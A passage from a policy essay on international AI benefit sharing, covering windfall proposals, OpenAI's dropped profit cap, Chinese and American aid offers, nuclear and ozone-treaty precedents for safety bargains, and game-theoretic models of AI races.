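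The company would still need somewhere to send the money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention a "Windfall Trust", which would hold a share of AI's returns on behalf of every living person. A trust that paid people directly would make it hard for donors to favour their allies. It would also have to find and pay billions of people, some of whom have no bank account or identity papers.

An international fund could start sooner, because it wouldn't have to wait for extraordinary profits. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members asked Secretary-General António Guterres to propose voluntary ways to pay for AI skills and infrastructure in developing countries. Guterres has since called for a global fund on AI, and in February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion. That is 0.4% of what the biggest American AI companies expect to spend on infrastructure this year.

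Such a fund could make aid less political by pooling the money, so that no donor alone decides who gets it. The UNICEF result shows that pooling isn't a complete safeguard. Donors can also earmark contributions for particular countries or purposes. One study in Dreher and colleagues' review found that governments increase earmarked aid shortly before they stand for election to the Security Council. A fund that banned earmarking and published its formula for choosing recipients would be harder to misuse, but it might attract less money because donors would get less in return.

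### Why aid budgets won't grow by themselves

The third source is government aid funded by the taxes AI companies pay. It needs no new institution, because these companies' governments already give aid. Richer donors can afford to give more, but donors' wealth is only weakly linked to how much aid they give.

In 1970 the UN General Assembly set a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid. The DAC countries together have never reached it. According to Dreher and colleagues, their average peaked at 0.54% in 1961, fell as low as 0.21% in 2001 and stood at 0.36% in 2022. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden met the target in 2024, and several of the largest donors, including the United States, Germany and Britain, have since made deep cuts.

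If AI added $1 trillion to the donors' combined income and they kept giving 0.36% of their income, aid would rise by $3.6 billion. Giving 0.7% of the added income would raise it by $7 billion. Either amount would fill Guterres's proposed fund, but donors would not be obliged to spend the extra money on AI, and a country could cut its aid in the same year its AI companies made record profits.

A poor country may also collect little tax from companies that sell to its people. A company can earn money from customers in Kenya and pay most of its tax in the United States or wherever it has moved its profits. Kenya then depends on another government's generosity for a share of income that came from Kenyans. A tax on digital services sold in Kenya would avoid this problem, although customers might pay part of it.

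### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI once made a similar promise, which is the best test so far of whether a company will keep one. A nonprofit controlled the company from the start. When OpenAI began taking outside investment in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Someone who invested $10 million could make at most $1 billion, and any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit, whose stated mission is to benefit all of humanity.

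The company dropped the cap in October 2025, when it reorganised as a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, then worth around $130 billion. It also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation said it would start by spending $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI.

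Whether the public lost by this depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the cap would have let investors take $1 trillion in total. If the company returned $1 trillion to its owners, the nonprofit would get $260 billion under the new arrangement, compared with nothing under the cap. If the company returned $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $1.3 trillion, leaving aside the extra shares, compared with $4 trillion under the cap. The new arrangement is therefore better for the nonprofit unless OpenAI's returns are extraordinary, in which case it is much worse. OpenAI designed the cap for extraordinary returns.

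The episode is a discouraging precedent for the Windfall Clause, which would also pay out only if profits were extraordinary. A cap costs investors little while huge profits are unlikely. Once such profits become plausible, investors have a strong reason to want the cap removed, and OpenAI needed their money. A windfall clause would have to be much harder to cancel. The foundation's stake is still very large, but nothing requires the foundation to spend it in poor countries.

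### China's programme

China has put AI for developing countries at the centre of its diplomacy. In October 2023, President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that promised no money. China argued that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. It also objected to technological monopolies and to coercive measures that disrupt the supply of AI, which was plainly a criticism of American export controls.

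The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) followed. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe signed its founding agreement a year later, just before the Shanghai conference, according to Beijing Review's *Fair access and shared benefits* (2026). Beijing Review, a state magazine, describes WAICO's purpose as sharing the opportunities of AI and closing the digital divide, but gives no budget.

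At the conference, Xi promised that China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over five years and enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI weather-warning system from the China Meteorological Administration. These are Chinese national pledges, and Beijing Review does not say that WAICO will deliver them.

The training offer is small. If China divided the places equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN, each would get seven or eight a year. That could help the weather service of a small island state but would hardly make a difference to India. The value of a place also depends on the course, since a week-long seminar for officials and a year in a laboratory may each count as one place.

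MAZU is more promising, because storms and floods kill people in countries that can't afford good forecasts. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite extreme weather prediction as one of the few current cases in which AI might be necessary to protect human rights. A system that saves lives in 30 countries would satisfy most of their arguments, whatever China's reasons for providing it.

Chen describes the Chinese offer as combining training and infrastructure with "a bid for greater influence over global governance". China offers help that poorer countries want, and it has also founded the organisation in which they will discuss the rules for AI. A government that benefits from the help has some reason to support China's views there, even if nobody asks it to.

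### The American partnership of 2024

The United States made a comparable offer under President Biden. In September 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The partners committed more than $100 million to give developing countries better access to computing, training and local data.

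The offer was weaker than its size suggested, because companies can count discounts and credits for their own services towards such a total, and a million dollars of cloud credits costs a cloud company much less than a million dollars. Credits also bring in future customers. They may be as useful as cash to a start-up that needs computing time, but they can't pay for other things, such as a generator.

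The administration that launched the partnership left office four months later. Its successor froze most foreign aid, closed the US Agency for International Development in July 2025 and built its AI diplomacy around exports. It is unclear how much of the $100 million reached developing countries. The companies run training schemes and give out credits abroad anyway, so even a full account of their spending wouldn't show how much the partnership added.

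The table compares the main offers and proposals.

| Scheme | Size | Who pays | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's pledges of July 2026 | 5,000 training places, weather warnings for 30 countries | China | China |
| American partnership of 2024 | More than $100 million | Mostly companies | The companies and the State Department |
| UN global fund on AI | $3 billion target | Voluntary donors | Undecided |
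| OpenAI Foundation | Stake worth about $130 billion in October 2025 | OpenAI's shareholders, through the foundation's stake | The foundation |
| Windfall Clause | Nothing until profits pass about $120 billion | Companies that sign | Undecided |

The largest sums are the least certain to reach poor countries. China's offer is modest, but it includes figures and a deadline, so anyone can check whether China has kept its word.

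### Has AI aid changed any votes?

Nobody has yet shown that AI aid changes how a country votes or what policies it adopts. WAICO is less than five months old, and official aid statistics don't separate AI from other digital projects. Researchers have also learned little so far from UN votes on AI. The General Assembly adopted both an American resolution on AI in March 2024 and a Chinese one on building AI capacity that July without a vote, so the voting record doesn't distinguish each country's friends from its rivals.

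WAICO's membership list can't settle the matter either, because governments already on good terms with China were the most likely to join. If members later vote with China, that wouldn't show that joining had influenced them. Researchers need something like the Security Council seat, which changes a country's position for reasons unrelated to its politics. The spread of MAZU to 30 countries might provide it. If the order in which they get the system depends on engineering, researchers could compare the votes of countries that already have it with the votes of those still waiting.

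Older aid gives some idea of what to expect. Dreher and colleagues cite China's use of aid to promote its claim to Taiwan as an obvious success in changing recipients' policies. Yet the same difference in voting that goes with 78% more American aid goes with only 3.5% more Chinese aid when the votes are China's, so China seems much less interested in rewarding votes in general. (The two estimates come from different periods and samples, which makes the comparison rough.)

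The public in a recipient country is harder to win over than its government. One study found that each completed Chinese project raised support for the Chinese government in the recipient country by about 3%, but another found that people in Africa who benefited from Chinese aid came to like China less. Donors probably can't count on gratitude for a free AI system, especially if it works badly in the local language.

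### When one project can serve both purposes

Aid can serve both the donor's influence and the recipient's development. *Identifying Mutual Interests* (Heidland, Michael and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "mutual interest" aid when the interests of donor and recipient align. It reviews the evidence on what donors gain and finds substantial economic, geopolitical and security benefits, though these vary greatly with the type of aid, how donors deliver it and the recipient's circumstances.

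The American programme against HIV/AIDS saved lives and, according to research in Dreher and colleagues' review, also substantially improved people's opinion of the United States. But in a smaller experiment in Bangladesh, people thought only slightly better of the United States when they learned it had paid for a local health project, and they didn't change their minds about its foreign policy.

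The UN's development agency, UNDP, goes further and suggests that donors may gain more by ignoring politics. Its *Reimagining development* simulates two ways of spending the same aid budgets. One follows need and past funding, and the other also rewards countries that voted with the donor. To keep both realistic, no budget could change by more than 15% a year and no country could receive more than a quarter of the money. UNDP concludes that "idealism" may be the most realistic path. The agency has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and a model trained on past aid can't predict how governments would react to a change of policy. Still, the idea is plausible, because a working clinic may earn a donor a good reputation for years, while the Security Council figures suggest that a donor that pays for votes has to keep paying.

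Development and influence conflict as goals when the donor has to choose whom to help first. Suppose China can install its weather system in only ten countries next year. If it picks those with the worst floods, it will save the most lives, but some of their governments may thank it and still vote against it. If it picks the ten friendliest governments, it may strengthen its ties with them, but people in more dangerous places will have to wait for the system.

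## Access in exchange for safety commitments

In a safety bargain, a state accepts limits on its AI in return for chips, models or money that outsiders can't get. It might agree to monitor its large data centres or have powerful models tested before release. A donor that wants votes at the UN, by contrast, usually leaves the recipient free to use AI as it likes. Dennis and colleagues explain safety bargains as an answer to a collective action problem. Every state is safer if all of them follow common standards, but a single state may do better by ignoring the standards while others keep to them. The threat of losing access to AI makes ignoring them less attractive.

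The argument rests on four premises:

- AI that people build or use in one country can seriously harm people in others.
- Countries that don't lead in AI could still undermine the safety rules.
- These countries value access to AI more than freedom from the rules.
- The leading countries can keep AI from those that refuse.

A government gains by accepting such an offer if the value of access, minus the cost of following the rules, is greater than the value of the AI it could get without joining. Suppose it values full access at $10 billion a year and the rules would cost it $1 billion. If it could get AI worth $7 billion without joining, joining would leave it $2 billion better off. If free models improved until it could get AI worth $9.5 billion without joining, joining would leave it $500 million worse off.

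### Which countries matter for safety

There is good evidence that AI can cause harm across borders. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, point out that people all over the world can use the same models online, and that someone could release an AI-designed pathogen far from where they designed it. Other harms stay mostly within one country. If a ministry uses a biased model to assess benefit claims, its own citizens suffer, and foreign governments have little reason to pay for a remedy.

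Countries far behind in AI could also undermine the rules, though this is less obvious because they can't train leading models themselves. Haydn Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a possible training run in 2030 that would need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five gigawatts of power. Malawi could not build such a model, in secret or otherwise. But a country like Malawi could still attract foreign developers with lax laws, or host a data centre that thieves can easily break into.

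The countries whose safety commitments matter most are those with plenty of money, electricity or engineers, such as the Gulf states and India. A leading AI state that cares only about safety has much less reason to offer the poorest countries generous access, because their commitments would change little.

The rules would also require little of most countries. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, would apply international standards only to models with capabilities that threaten global security, and leave everything else to national law. A country with no such models would give up only the option of building them freely. But some governments value that option, and Dennis and colleagues warn that states may stay out if they fear for their own AI industries. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* predicts that many countries outside the frontier will join only if they get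 a share of the benefits.

### Withholding access when good models are free

Leading states can withhold chips more easily than almost any other technology. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods that suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Smugglers still get chips through, but it would be hard to smuggle enough for a whole country's needs.

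The best open-weight models, however, are less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A state that refuses the rules therefore lacks the last several months of progress and, more importantly, the computing power to run a good model for millions of people. A ministry there could give its analysts a free Chinese model tomorrow, but it would struggle to offer the same model to every school.

Cheap open-weight models thus weaken the bargain without destroying it. They raise the value of staying outside it, so the leading states have to offer more. They also make the rules harder to enforce, because an outsider can remove a downloaded model's safeguards.

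Whether the leading states can withhold AI depends largely on China. O'Keefe suggests that members could restrict exports of the weights of high-risk models, but this would achieve little unless China did the same, because Chinese companies publish many of the best open models. O'Keefe also concedes that the scheme would be "seriously weakened" if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside.

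### The nuclear bargain

Most proposals for such a bargain borrow from nuclear energy. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower offered to help other countries use nuclear technology peacefully. Secrecy had failed to preserve the American monopoly, since the Soviet Union and Britain had already tested their own bombs. The United States began supplying research reactors, fuel and training in return for promises of peaceful use. In 1957, governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to spread nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverted it to weapons.

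The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 formalised this exchange. Members without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections of their nuclear material, known as safeguards. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge, with particular regard for developing countries.

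The treaty doesn't state how much help a country will get. The IAEA provides some through its technical cooperation programme, which started in 1958 with small items such as a single instrument or training course. By 2010 it was spending $114 million a year on 890 projects, many of them in medicine, farming and safety. That came to roughly $1 million for each recipient country, while one power reactor costs billions. O'Keefe acknowledges that some people in the Global South understandably think such programmes have delivered less than they promised.

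Article IV also left a gap that suppliers have never fully closed. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb, and the treaty doesn't forbid members to build such a plant. Iran defended its enrichment programme as a right under Article IV. The United States has persuaded a few partners to give up making nuclear fuel, starting with the United Arab Emirates in 2009 and later Taiwan. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American think tank, calls this commitment the "Gold Standard". Washington has not insisted on it everywhere. Vietnam, for example, got its agreement in 2014 without making a binding promise.

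Suppliers were also slow to cut off countries outside the treaty. India never signed it, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The United States did not require its customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities until 1978, and the other main suppliers followed in 1992. In 2008 these suppliers made an exception for India, which could then buy civilian nuclear technology while keeping its bombs. India was a large market and a useful partner against China. AI suppliers would be tempted to make the same exception for a large country that refused safety rules.

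Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s. The bargain probably helped keep the number low, but so did American security guarantees, sanctions and the difficulty of building a bomb.

### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

The nuclear bargain may have partly undermined its own purpose if peaceful help makes weapons easier to build. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) tested this with data on about 2,470 cases of civilian nuclear cooperation, most of them agreements between two governments. For each country and year, he compared the number of agreements signed so far with whether the country was seeking nuclear weapons. Countries with more agreements were more likely to seek weapons and eventually to acquire them. This was true even of help that looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, and Fuhrmann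 concluded that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann found very little evidence that concern about proliferation explained which states received civilian nuclear help. Suppliers mostly helped for strategic reasons, such as strengthening an ally. Offering AI access in exchange for safety commitments likewise can't encourage good behaviour if providers give their friends access regardless of how they behave.

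A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian help first, so the ambition may cause the agreements in Fuhrmann's study rather than the other way round. Several researchers debated the findings with Fuhrmann in the same journal (*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Kroenig's own research concerns a much narrower kind of help, such as bomb designs and plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

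*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) cites later research on the IAEA's own technical cooperation between 1972 and 2000. That research separated nuclear fuel and reactor projects, such as prospecting for uranium, from projects in fields such as medicine. The average country had 0.7 fuel and reactor projects at a time. Raising the number to 4.1 increased the predicted chance that a country had a weapons programme in a given year from 0.14% to 0.75%. For a country like Iran in 2000, the same change added 12 percentage points to the predicted chance.

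Agreements between governments no longer had a clear effect once the researchers took IAEA help into account. Countries without weapons programmes tended to have slightly more medical and industrial projects than countries with them. The researchers found some sign that fuel and reactor projects increased before weapons programmes began, but they accept that the influence probably runs both ways. The connection was direct in Pakistan, where a former IAEA inspector told them that all the uranium in the weapons programme came from sources the agency had helped to develop.

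Miller's own conclusion about power stations is more reassuring. He looked at every country from 1954 to 2000 and calculated how often one started a weapons programme.

| Country's situation in a given year | Chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|
| No power reactor running | 0.25% |
| Power reactor running | 0.17% |
| No power reactor running or under construction | 0.20% |
| Power reactor running or under construction | 0.51% |

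The last figure represents only about four cases, so it is less alarming than it looks. After Miller allowed for wealth and industry, countries with reactors running or under construction had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But he had so few weapons programmes to study that his data can't rule out a moderate effect.

Miller argues that nuclear power stations might restrain a government from seeking nuclear weapons because they attract inspectors and spies and give the country something to lose. When he wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so sanctions could have cut off many countries' fuel. Governments that wanted to hide a weapons programme, such as Israel's, did better without a civilian nuclear power industry.

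These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies counted different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Knowledge and uranium can make a bomb easier to build, while dependence on foreign fuel makes trying to build one riskier. If AI works similarly, a provider should be more cautious about sharing skills and model weights, which the recipient keeps, than computing time, which the recipient needs every day. The comparison is limited because, as O'Keefe points out, AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium.

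### Paying countries to comply

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, used a different kind of payment. Its members agreed to phase out chemicals such as CFCs, which were then common in refrigerators. Poorer countries had done little of the damage and didn't want to pay for the remedy. China and India joined only after the members agreed in 1990 to set up the Multilateral Fund, which rich countries finance.

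The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund covers the extra cost to developing countries of replacing chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Suppose a refrigerator factory in India would have spent $3 million on new machines anyway, but machines that use a safer chemical cost $4 million. The fund would pay the additional $1 million. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves the money. The protocol also restricts trade in the chemicals with non-members, so developing countries that stay out lose trade as well as funding. Every UN member has joined, and the world has phased out nearly all of the chemicals the protocol originally covered.

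The Multilateral Fund offers countries a much safer incentive than the nuclear bargain does. The nuclear bargain gives them the technology it is trying to control, while the fund pays them to replace what it is trying to eliminate. A government that cheats after taking the fund's money has a more modern factory, whereas one that cheats on the nuclear bargain could have the beginnings of a weapon.

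An AI fund designed this way could pay for regulators, safety tests and better security at data centres. But it would give very little to the poorest countries, because a country with no advanced AI has almost no compliance costs to cover. Brazil, for example, might receive a useful sum, while Malawi would get hardly anything. It also helped the ozone negotiators that industry could make safer substitutes for CFCs, whereas nobody can yet supply an AI model that is as useful as existing models and reliably harmless.

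### What the AI proposals offer

O'Keefe's plan follows the Atoms for Peace model most closely. The United States and its democratic allies would lead a group open to most states that agree to regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits and keep high-risk systems from non-members. The states that gain most from AI would have to contribute, and recipients would help decide what they get, which might be subsidised models, computing power reserved for them, training or cash. A member that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and software.

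Trager and colleagues rely mainly on trade. They propose a new International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies, based on whether a country's laws and regulators met minimum standards, much as the Financial Action Task Force assesses countries' controls on money laundering. National regulators would still deal with the companies, which would make it easier to protect trade secrets. States without enough expertise could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

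Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them chips. A country might have to impose these bans to keep its own certificate. Governments normally have to organise themselves to punish a rule-breaker, but under this scheme the punishment would happen unless they organised to prevent it.

This scheme depends less on withholding AI than the others do. An uncertified country could download a free model, but other countries could still refuse to buy what it produced with that model. The import ban would be very difficult to enforce, however, because a customs officer inspecting a car can't tell which AI model helped to design it.

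Belfield proposes an international agency that would both promote access to AI and monitor safeguards, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only countries with a certified system of regulation could import the most advanced chips. The plan assumes that better AI will continue to require much more computing power. Belfield acknowledges that the case for it would be much weaker if developers found ways to train dangerous models with far fewer chips.

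Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a "conditional AI safety treaty" under which government safety institutes would examine any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. If they found the risk unacceptable, the state responsible would have to ensure the developer paused work on the model. Benefit sharing and trade appear only as incentives to join.

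| Proposal | What members receive | Who can join | What members must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Chips and a choice of models, computing power, training or cash | Most states that accept the package | Regulate frontier AI, share benefits and keep high-risk AI from non-members |
| Trager and colleagues | Trade with other members and help with monitoring | States that meet the standards | Regulate AI and probably ban AI-related trade with uncertified states |
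| Belfield | Advanced chips and shared benefits | States with certified regulation | Regulate frontier AI and accept monitoring |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Benefits and trade, not yet specified | Any state, but the treaty needs the United States and China | Pause models that safety institutes find too risky |

All four proposals describe the duties in much more detail than the benefits. None specifies a quantity of chips or a sum of money, so a government could estimate what joining would require but not what it would gain. A serious offer would state how much a government would receive and when. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also specified no amounts, and developing countries later had to campaign for more technical cooperation.

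American policy has come closer to a narrower bargain. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended sorting countries into tiers for chip exports and using chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states". The Gulf agreements work roughly this way, but their security rules are meant mainly to keep chips from China, so a company in Abu Dhabi could follow them fully and still train a dangerous model.

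### Would sharing spread dangerous capabilities?

A government could join, collect its chips and models, and then leave. Dennis and colleagues list wider access to dangerous capabilities among the main risks of benefit sharing. O'Keefe acknowledges the problem and argues that any scheme has to be "robust" to members that defect. Sharing model weights offers no protection against defection because a government that leaves can keep using them, while sharing chips offers some because they need replacing.

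Providers can supervise access through an API by checking who is using the model, blocking dangerous requests and closing accounts. A health ministry could then use an advanced model to track an outbreak, while the provider blocked requests for ways to make the virus more contagious. If the ministry had a copy of the model's weights, an employee or a thief could remove that safeguard.

Supervision reduces the danger but doesn't eliminate it, since people find ways around safeguards. Supervised access to a model adds little risk if a similar open-weight model can already answer the same dangerous questions. The added risk is greatest for the newest models, which are also the ones that would most persuade a country to join.

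The recipient gives up independence in exchange for this safety. The provider may see sensitive data, and it can cut off a ministry that has followed every rule, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could also use the threat of withdrawal to force unrelated concessions. An agreement could limit such threats by listing the only grounds for suspending access and letting an independent body decide whether they apply.

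O'Keefe hopes that chips might eventually offer a compromise by blocking certain risky uses even after export. Until then, providers could sensibly follow the evidence from nuclear aid by sharing medical and agricultural tools on easy terms, offering supervised access to the strongest models, and reserving model weights and very large chip clusters for countries that accept close monitoring.

Some sharing should have no conditions. Dennis and colleagues give the examples of AI that detects disease outbreaks or defends computer networks, and point out that the United States shares satellite-tracking data even with China to prevent collisions in space. Denying an outbreak detector to a country that rejected the safety rules would also endanger its neighbours, including those that had accepted the rules.

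### The talks of autumn 2026

No government is known to have received chips or models in exchange for limiting dangerous AI of its own. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel would let the two countries share warnings, which could be valuable in an emergency, but it wouldn't give either country more access to AI.

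When the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's account said AI should remain "always under human control". *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement.

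None of these accounts mentions chips, models or money being offered in return for safety commitments. The two governments do bargain over chips, but in exchange for rare earths and tariff relief. Linking the two sets of talks would give China a reason to accept safety rules, but it would also give each government a reason to abandon them whenever a trade dispute flared up.

Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" is broader. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on November 30 that Britain would pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. "Beneficial use" could eventually cover sharing, but the proposal so far names no resources, recipients or conditions of access.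 Britain will need the agreement of G20 members such as India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. If the Future of Life Institute is right about what such countries want, they will ask what they would receive in return for signing.

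## Sharing the gains to discourage racing

A government that expects to lose badly if a rival builds the most powerful AI first has a strong reason to hurry, and hurrying leaves less time for safety tests. The leader in such a race could promise its rivals part of the winnings if they slow down or stop competing. Dennis and colleagues explain that rivals who believe the promise have less to lose by coming second, and may expect to gain more from the shared benefits than from a risky race. Unlike a safety bargain, which rewards countries for following rules, this kind of deal rewards them for letting another country win.

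### What a leader could offer

*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) describes two strategic uses of benefit sharing for the US government. It could attract countries into a coalition for safe AI development, as in O'Keefe's plan. It could also protect the American lead, so that the leading project could slow down and work on safety without being overtaken. A rival such as China might receive specialised AI systems useful mainly for defence in return for stopping certain high-risk work and not stealing the weights of American models. An ally such as Taiwan might receive money and military protection for supplying the American project and supporting stricter export controls.

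A leading country may have less time to pause than its lead suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. It distinguishes this lag from the "catch-up time", which is how long the leader could stop work and still stay ahead. The catch-up time can be shorter than six months if the follower now has more computing power than the leader had at the same stage.

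Justen doubts that ordinary benefits would persuade a state to give up its own advanced AI programme. The United States might have to share power as well, for example by handing over model weights or granting a veto over important decisions. Benefits and power overlap, since a very large payment that the leading state can't take back also makes the recipient stronger.

### A worked illustration

To see how such a deal could work, suppose two states are competing for a prize worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. If both race, the leader has an 80% chance of winning, the follower has a 20% chance, and each spends 5. Their haste also adds a 5% chance of a disaster in which each would lose 100, an average loss of 5. Racing is therefore worth 20 − 5 − 5 = 10 to the follower and 80 − 5 − 5 = 70 to the leader.

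If the follower stands down, the leader wins for certain and neither side bears those costs. To do as well as they would by racing, the follower needs at least 10 and the leader needs to keep at least 70. Any promised share between 10% and 30% of the prize therefore suits both. The width of that range, 20, is what the two sides together save by not racing, so a more dangerous race widens the range of acceptable shares. If racing added a 10% chance of disaster instead of 5%, the range would be 5% to 35%.

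The follower has to give up the race now and collect its share later. If it thinks the leader will keep its promise with probability q, it needs to be promised a share of at least 10% ÷ q. At q = 0.5 that is 20%, which the leader would still be willing to give. Once q falls below one third, the follower needs more than 30%, which is more than the leader would give, so no deal is possible. Raising the offer would not restore trust, because a leader that planned to cheat could promise any amount.

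Now suppose the leader shares technology, and this raises the follower's chance of winning a race to 35%.

| | Without shared technology | With shared technology |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's chance of winning a race | 20% | 35% |
| Value of racing to the follower | 10 | 25 |
| Value of racing to the leader | 70 | 55 |
| Promised shares that suit both | 10% to 30% | 25% to 45% |
| Lowest trust (q) at which a deal exists | one third | five ninths |

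Promising the follower money makes losing the race less bad for it without making it better at racing. Sharing technology also makes it a stronger competitor, so it will demand a larger share and must trust the leader more before it stops racing.

The follower also has a reason to speed up before any talks begin. If it raised its own chance of winning from 20% to 35%, both ends of the bargaining range would rise by 15 points. The follower could gain by spending a little less than 15 points on a faster programme, even if it never meant to finish the race. Justen warns of this perverse incentive, which would be strongest if the leader were known to offer generous deals.

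### How rivalry affects safety

The illustration treats the danger of a race as fixed, but racers can decide how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models this choice. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance that this AI works without disaster equals the winner's level of safety.

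A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When nobody knows how capable any team is, and there are n teams, the chance of disaster is:

1 − μ ÷ (e × n), or zero if this is negative

When μ = 1 and two teams compete with full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to zero. With five teams, the chance is 80% at full enmity and 60% at half enmity.

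Promising a rival a share of the gains works like lowering enmity, because the loser gets something when the other side succeeds. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this model to study companies that sign such a clause. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest sharing technology to lower enmity. Their model can't show whether sharing technology would backfire, because in the model a team's capability doesn't depend on what others share with it.

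Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, included the gap between racers. In their model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster costs each state 1, while losing the race costs the loser e, which measures enmity and is less than 1. They found that lower enmity never increased the danger of the safest outcome the two states could sustain.

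Closing the gap between leader and follower sometimes increased the danger and sometimes reduced it. A follower with little chance of winning tends to wait, so technology that makes it a serious contender can also make it reckless. But a capable follower that fears defeat may already be taking risks with technology it barely understands. Catching up would let it deploy equally powerful technology more safely, and it may become more careful. A leader would have to know which kind of follower it faced to tell whether sharing technology would help.

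Sharing safety research can also backfire. Stafford and colleagues found that making the most powerful version of a technology somewhat safer could raise the overall risk, because states that had avoided using it would start to do so. A large enough improvement would still reduce the risk.

### When shared technology keeps the leader honest

The illustration assumes the follower trusts the leader, but that trust may depend on the form of the deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one. The follower does no research, and the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes. The leader keeps sharing because the follower remains close enough to be a threat.

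Cash payments may lack this protection. While the leader pays and the follower stops racing, the gap between them grows until the follower can no longer race effectively. The leader then has no reason to keep paying, and a follower that expects this will refuse to stop. A single large payment doesn't solve the problem, because the follower could take the money and keep racing.

In the illustration, no deal would be possible if the follower saw only a 30% chance that a promise of money would be kept. If sharing technology raised that to 60%, the follower would need a share of about 42% (25% ÷ 0.6), and the leader could afford up to 45%. Sharing the technology would raise the follower's price but make a deal possible.

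Stafford and Trager also found cases in which only payments worked. Sharing technology worked better than paying when ordinary discoveries came quickly but the decisive breakthrough was probably far off. This seriously limits the usefulness of sharing, because the temptation to race is likely to be strongest when the breakthrough seems near.

In some cases, cooperation also depends on the size of the gap between leader and follower. In one example, both sides cooperated when the leader was two discoveries ahead. The follower preferred to race when the gap was one, and the leader preferred to stop sharing when it was three or more. Stafford and Trager see a similar pattern in the nuclear bargain, where the nuclear powers offered help with civilian nuclear technology partly because several other countries could soon have built a bomb.

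### Whether fear of disaster is enough

If a disaster would hurt everyone, racers might hold back without being promised anything. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not. The model concerns two states that are about to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. Deployment costs I, and the AI is safe with probability π. If it is safe, it is worth V, of which the second state gets a share S. If it isn't, both states lose D. The payoffs are:

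First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

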